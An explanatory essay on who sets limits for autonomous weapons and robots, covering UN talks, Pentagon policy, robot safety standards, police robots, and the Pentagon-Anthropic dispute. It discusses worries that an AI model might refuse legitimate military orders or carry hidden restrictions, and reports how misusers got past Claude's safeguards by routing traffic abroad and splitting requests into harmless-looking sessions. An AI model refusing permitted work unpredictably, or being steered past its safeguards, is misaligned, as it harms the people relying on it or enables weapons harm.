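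The remaining references to human control may require little. Before the text was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that these references create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control, and that a weapon may act by itself within limits a person has authorised beforehand. Other governments need not share this interpretation, but the text is non-binding and a court is unlikely to rule on which reading is correct.

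### Two more years

The experts' report went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference start negotiations. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that governments agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028.

Under a compromise over the choice of verb, the experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross had wanted one drafted within a year.

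The size of the majority in favour of a treaty depends on what counts as support. By September, 76 states had backed opening negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members (55%). In November, nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, Mother Jones reports, while the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The largest count comes from October, when 163 states supported a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for an instrument. Voting for a resolution commits a government to very little, so the smaller figures are better evidence of who would accept a binding treaty soon.

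These majorities cannot decide anything in the CCW, where a single objection blocks an agreement. Supporters could take the issue to the General Assembly, which votes, or negotiate a treaty by themselves, as the mine ban's supporters did. A treaty made either way would probably leave out the countries with the most advanced weapons. It could still bind many buyers and some suppliers of parts, and it might make the weapons harder to justify politically. The case for staying in the CCW is that a weak rule that Russia and the United States follow might save more people than a strong one that they ignore. That case is weaker if they accept only rules that require nothing new of them.

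A treaty would also not cover much of the harm drones now cause to civilians. Mother Jones cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous. If people selected the targets, the strikes would fall outside the September text's description of an autonomous weapon, and the existing law on distinction and proportionality would apply instead.

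### Russia, China and Britain

Russia wants the talks to stay in the CCW and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate accepted that the law of war applies fully and that human control is an important way to ensure compliance. But the delegate also said that states should decide for themselves what form the control takes, which would let a government agree to control its weapons while keeping the right to define "control".

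China took a softer line at the same meeting and supported developing rules within the CCW. Since 2018 it has said it favours banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it has not proposed banning their development. It also defines unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Its 2022 paper described them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start and that learn beyond what people expect. A drone that chose all its own targets would apparently be acceptable if a person could still switch it off.

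Britain's position is closer to the American one. Its defence ministry has said that Britain has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, and its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets. Neither assurance is a law, so ministers can reconsider both without asking Parliament, and they can reinterpret "context-appropriate" without announcing it. In September, Britain welcomed the experts' text and wanted the next mandate to preserve the consensus behind it, which would also preserve the Russian and American veto.

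### What Pentagon policy requires

The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and an officer can exercise that judgement well before an attack, when deciding where to send the weapon and what it may look for.

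The Directive, whose text is reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2023), covers weapons from design to use, including non-lethal ones. Weapons must be robust enough to make failures rare and limit their consequences. If a weapon's behaviour changes, for example because its software has learned from new data, it must be tested again.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development starts and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will work as intended against an enemy who adapts and that operators can understand and control it.

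Semi-autonomous weapons are among the weapons exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. An autonomous gun that selected people as targets would not qualify for the second exemption and would need the senior officials' approval. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need, but not the legal check.

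These requirements are real obstacles, and a developer cannot avoid them by calling a weapon defensive. But everyone who can approve, waive or rewrite them works for the same department, under the same president. The new version that Donald Trump ordered in June 2026 had not come out by late September, when the 90 days were up or nearly up, so the 2023 rules remain the last published ones. The main question about the new version is whether it keeps the senior review, since it could retain the phrase about human judgement but remove the officials who enforce it.

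In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. The doctrine expects AI to start actions. Its reasoning, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, is that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas, whatever automated tools they use.

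The Pentagon says a human stays in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the department determines which decisions are critical, and a later official could withdraw that assurance without changing any rule.

### What Congress has proposed

A law would be harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what the weapons would need:

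- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to follow what the weapon is doing;
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that restores manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

The bill would also write the Directive's review process into law, create a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help select nuclear targets, which a rival bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

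The requirement for records is particularly useful because it would restore, for American weapons, part of what the UN text lost. The testing requirement may be harder to meet because it relies on a Pentagon office whose proposed budget the department has cut by two-thirds.

The committee largely endorses the weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes this command as similar to one the Pentagon is already planning. Only the Senate's version of the bill includes the command, and the final bill may omit it.

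The organisation that will use autonomous weapons has a firmer timetable than the rules for them. In a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon aims to have its Autonomous Warfare Command working by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate whatever powers are already available if Congress does not pass the legislation. The Army also plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 financial year.

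### From a treaty to a software setting

Governments, defence ministries, commanders and operators all help set the limits on an armed drone. For example, a government accepts the legal rule that its army may attack only military objects. The defence ministry turns that rule into policy, for instance by requiring a drone to stay within the time and area its commander intended. The commander then orders ten drones to search a mapped area for armoured vehicles from 6:00 to 6:30. Finally, an operator loads the map, the time limit, the list of vehicle types and the level of certainty required for an attack.

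Each step makes the rule more precise, and each gives someone an opportunity to loosen it:

| Level | Who can loosen the limit | How they can do it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A government | Withdraw, or record a narrow interpretation | Every other member |
| Ministry policy | Senior officials | Rewrite it, waive it or reclassify the weapon | The public, if the ministry publishes the change |
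| Commander's order | The commander | Extend the area, the time or the permitted targets | The unit and its headquarters |
| Software setting | The operator or programmer | Add a target type or lower the required certainty | Possibly nobody |

Ukraine's rule that a person must confirm each target is at the second level, so officials can discuss relaxing it without leaving any treaty.

Small changes at different levels also multiply. Suppose each of the ten drones looks at one civilian vehicle a minute for 30 minutes, and its software mistakes 0.2% of them for armoured vehicles. The drones would look at 300 civilian vehicles and wrongly pick out 0.6 on average. Then headquarters sends 20 drones instead of ten, the commander allows an hour instead of half an hour, and the operator lowers the required certainty, which doubles the error rate to 0.4%. The expected number of mistakes is now:

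20 × 60 × 0.004 = 4.8

That is eight times as many, ignoring the drones that stop searching after hitting something. The figures are invented, but changes like these do multiply each other's effects. Nobody in the example has broken a treaty or rewritten a policy, and each of the three may consider their own change modest. Somebody would have to consider the changes together to see that the attack was no longer the one the lawyers had approved.

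A limit set high in the chain of command does not help much unless someone can check the settings on each drone. An army could make this possible fairly cheaply by saving a copy of each drone's map, target list and certainty threshold on the ground before launch. An investigator could then compare the copy with the commander's order, even if the drone exploded or lost its link.

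## Who sets the limits on robots outside war, and what can their makers forbid?

The limits on a factory arm or a household robot usually start as a general duty in product safety law. Parliament requires the machine to be safe, and a committee of engineers turns that requirement into numerical limits on force and speed.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

ISO, which publishes the standards for factory arms and home robots, is a federation of national standards bodies. Those bodies send experts to its committees, and many of the experts work for companies that make, install or test robots. A committee drafts a standard, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. The finished standard is voluntary. Manufacturers' engineers know best how their machines fail, but their employers don't want limits that their own products cannot meet.

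A standard becomes binding when a law or regulator adopts it, or when a customer makes it a term of a contract, as a factory owner can when buying a robot arm. The United States has no federal workplace rule specific to robots, so safety inspectors rely on employers' general duty to remove recognised hazards. They can cite an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was well known.

EU laws set broad safety requirements, and a manufacturer that follows a standard on the EU's official list can presume that its product meets them. A manufacturer that uses another method has to show that the result is safe enough, which adds work and legal risk. As a result, a table of pain thresholds in a voluntary standard can in practice determine which robots go on sale.

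### New rules in Europe, China and Britain

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can still certify most machines themselves, but they will need an outside assessor if a safety function depends on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This requirement would cover a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people, but not a laser scanner that stops an arm at a fixed distance. Many person detectors use a network that stopped learning before it left the factory, and it is less clear whether the requirement covers them.

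The Regulation excludes weapons and machines built specially for the police or the armed forces. It also excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. The maker of a humanoid robot sold for housework might argue that the robot is such an appliance.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, such as keeping logs and allowing human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

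In February 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a standards system for humanoids and other robots with AI. Its six parts cover common terms, computing, limbs, whole machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The system is mostly a plan for which standards to write, so a manufacturer cannot yet test a robot against much of it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than the one in Waymo's comparison, which uses an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure, since nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone.

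The Act makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and it protects the person in the driving seat from most driving charges while the vehicle drives itself. It also makes withholding or falsifying safety information a crime. The Act should make it harder to blame an ordinary owner for a software fault, but it would not have helped someone like Rafaela Vasquez, who was supervising a test car in Tempe.

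Household humanoids have no equivalent limits. No rule yet sets how hard one may hit a toddler if it falls, or how reliably it must recognise a hot pan before a company may sell it. The EU already requires all consumer products to be safe, and from 9 December 2026 its new liability rules will treat software as a product. But these laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and they give engineers no figure to design to. Some home robots also hand unfamiliar tasks to a remote worker, and no robot standard specifies what the robot must do if the connection drops while the worker is using it to lift a person.

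### Police and security robots

Local politicians have set most of the limits on police robots, and the best-known cases involve machines that people controlled remotely. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas, Texas, killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him and detonated the charge, killing him. This was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone.

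Officers decided whom to kill, drove the robot to him and set off the explosive, so the robot was not autonomous. Using it removed one of the usual reasons for police to kill, immediate danger to a nearby officer, although the gunman could still have shot others. The police chief approved the plan that night, without a policy written for such a case.

A California law of 2021 requires elected local bodies to approve how their police use military equipment. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors therefore had to vote on its police department's robots, which were also remotely controlled. On 29 November 2022 the board approved a policy that let senior officers use the robots to kill as a last resort, when lives were at imminent risk. The department said it would not fit guns to them but might attach explosives, much as police did in Dallas. After a week of protests, the board banned the use of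 robots to kill for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

The board voted in public, before an emergency, which gave residents time to object. But the policy applied to only one city, and a later board can change it with another vote.

Security robots that patrol by themselves are generally unarmed, and their hazards are more like those of a factory vehicle. The parents of a 16-month-old boy said that a Knightscope patrol robot knocked him over and ran over his foot at a shopping centre in California in 2016. The company said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he had run into it.

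US states have started to legislate on robots. In 2025 North Dakota extended its harassment and stalking laws to cover the use of robots. A Massachusetts bill would ban making, selling or using a robot or drone with a weapon mounted on it, with exceptions for the armed forces, their contractors and bomb squads. The bill does not distinguish between remote-controlled and autonomous robots. That is sensible for a ban on private owners, because a neighbour's armed robot is alarming whether or not a person is controlling it.

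### The 2022 pledge

Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, supports the Massachusetts bill and had already made a voluntary pledge. In October 2022, it and five other companies, including Agility Robotics and China's Unitree, promised in an open letter not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, not to help others do so, and to review customers' plans where they could. They said they did not object to existing technologies that countries use to defend themselves.

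The pledge has no penalties and binds only those who signed. Ghost Robotics did not sign, and its four-legged robot had appeared with a rifle on its back at a US Army trade show in 2021. The pledge is also hard to keep after a robot is sold. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed remotely controlled robot dogs with rifles during an exercise in Cambodia, and observers identified them as Unitree models. Unitree has said it does not sell to the Chinese military. That could be true even if the observers were right, because anyone can buy such a robot from a dealer and bolt a gun to it.

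### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In principle, a contract gives a maker more power than a pledge does. The most serious test so far is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the dispute, mostly from undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed uses such as offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction before Claude could go onto a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two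 bans.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

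Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He formally applied the label on 3 March. The next day, his under secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

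### The arguments on each side

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war.

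The Pentagon also worried that Claude might fail to do a task when troops depended on it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. The Pentagon first alleged that Anthropic could alter or switch off Claude during an operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that the company might put hidden restrictions into a future version.

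Anthropic's argument was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that a government that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly.

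The argument from democracy is strong on whether to fight a war or which side's tanks to attack. It is weaker on whether a product works, because a maker has tested its model in ways a buyer may not have. Evidence that language models are unreliable supports both sides. A robot planner that stops refusing after a small change to a picture should not choose whom to kill, but an army also has reason to worry that a model might refuse a legitimate order just as unpredictably.

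The word "lawful" protects people less than it may seem to, because American policy already permits autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. A supplier's ban was therefore one of the few limits on American autonomous weapons that officials could not lift by themselves, though they can find another supplier. Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

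### Two courts, two answers

The government had applied the label under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court suspended the measures before it within weeks. The federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the label under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two final rulings also went opposite ways:

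| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had no real evidence that it would sabotage its model | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military needed |
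| Does Anthropic's motive matter? | Yes, the law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary | No, good intentions do not remove the risk |
| Effect | Bars agencies from carrying out the president's order, and lifts the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in work for the department |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a threat. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority relied on Anthropic's statement that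 it builds restrictions into Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law does not cover a contractor that is open about its restrictions. At the May hearing, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of sabotage. A supplier that states in the contract what its product may not do has hidden nothing, and the buyer can go elsewhere. The majority answers that restrictions inside a model are harder to inspect than a contract clause. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. That reasoning would cover almost any AI company that trains its models to refuse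 certain requests.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

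In both rulings, the courts considered how far the government may go in punishing a company that insists on a ban on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether such a ban is wise, and Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

### What a maker can enforce

Anthropic's ban would remain weak in practice even if the company won completely in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restriction on military use was "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means, and it cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude or read the requests that military users type. Nor can the company alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The military version records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

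Before delivery, the company can still train a model to refuse some tasks, a possibility that worried the appeals court. But this training relies on what a request looks like, and a request to sort images of vehicles can look the same whether the result goes to an analyst or a drone.

Anthropic has much more control over customers who use Claude through its own servers, but some of them have also used Claude to work on weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a small group in Russia, probably freelancers, who set out to build a swarm of explosive drones. Anthropic does not sell to users in Russia, so the group routed its traffic through rented servers elsewhere.

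The group used Claude to write and test software for most of the system:

- coordination between the drones, so that the swarm could continue after losing some of its members;
- guidance that used the onboard camera to steer a drone to its target and give the order to detonate;
- a small language model on the drone that would choose whether to attack, observe or return to base;
- a way to locate enemy drone operators from their radio signals.

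The developers also trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage. It sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly" and exempted Russian equipment. Its target categories included "person". By design, the drones could select a target and detonate without anyone's approval. If the finished system had worked as planned, it would have been the kind of autonomous weapon that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon build with Claude.

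The project began in mid-May 2026 and Anthropic had shut it down by August, so it lasted about three and a half months at most. The group ran the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic reports no flight or attack. The developers claimed that Russia's defence ministry funded them, but Anthropic could not confirm this. All of this comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. But the account also embarrasses the company, which makes it more believable.

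Claude could help build the drone by writing its code, without running on the drone itself, a possibility people usually overlook when they picture such a ban. The code remained on the developers' computers after Anthropic closed their accounts. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had also already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. Anthropic's filters blocked many of that group's requests but not all, partly because the group split the work into sessions that each looked harmless.

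A ban can still slow weapons developers, and the delay matters more as the models improve. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at improving the software of a drone or missile, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). But developers who lose access can turn to a model that they run themselves. A Chinese researcher described in Anthropic's report, who was building software to choose air-defence targets, was already running one alongside Claude.

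Chip makers have even less control over what customers do. In late 2024, the cheapest kit for Nvidia's Jetson Orin, the computer in the Russian drones sent against Zaporizhzhia, cost $249. Even if Nvidia sells none in Russia, a buyer in another country can resell them there.

| Product | What its maker can see after delivery | What its maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Anthropic's servers | The requests and the code it writes | Block requests and close accounts |
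| Claude on Pentagon systems | Nothing directly | Sue over a breach it learns about, or withhold the next version |
| A model that users download and run | Nothing, unless users report back | Very little |
| A Jetson Orin from a reseller | Nothing, unless someone recovers it | Stop supplying the reseller, if it can trace the sale |

Nvidia could try to gain more control by making each module check in with a server before it runs. Factories and farms with poor connections would object, and a drone that flies without a radio link could not check in during flight. The drone could check in before launch, but a request sent from a workshop in a third country would look like any other customer's.
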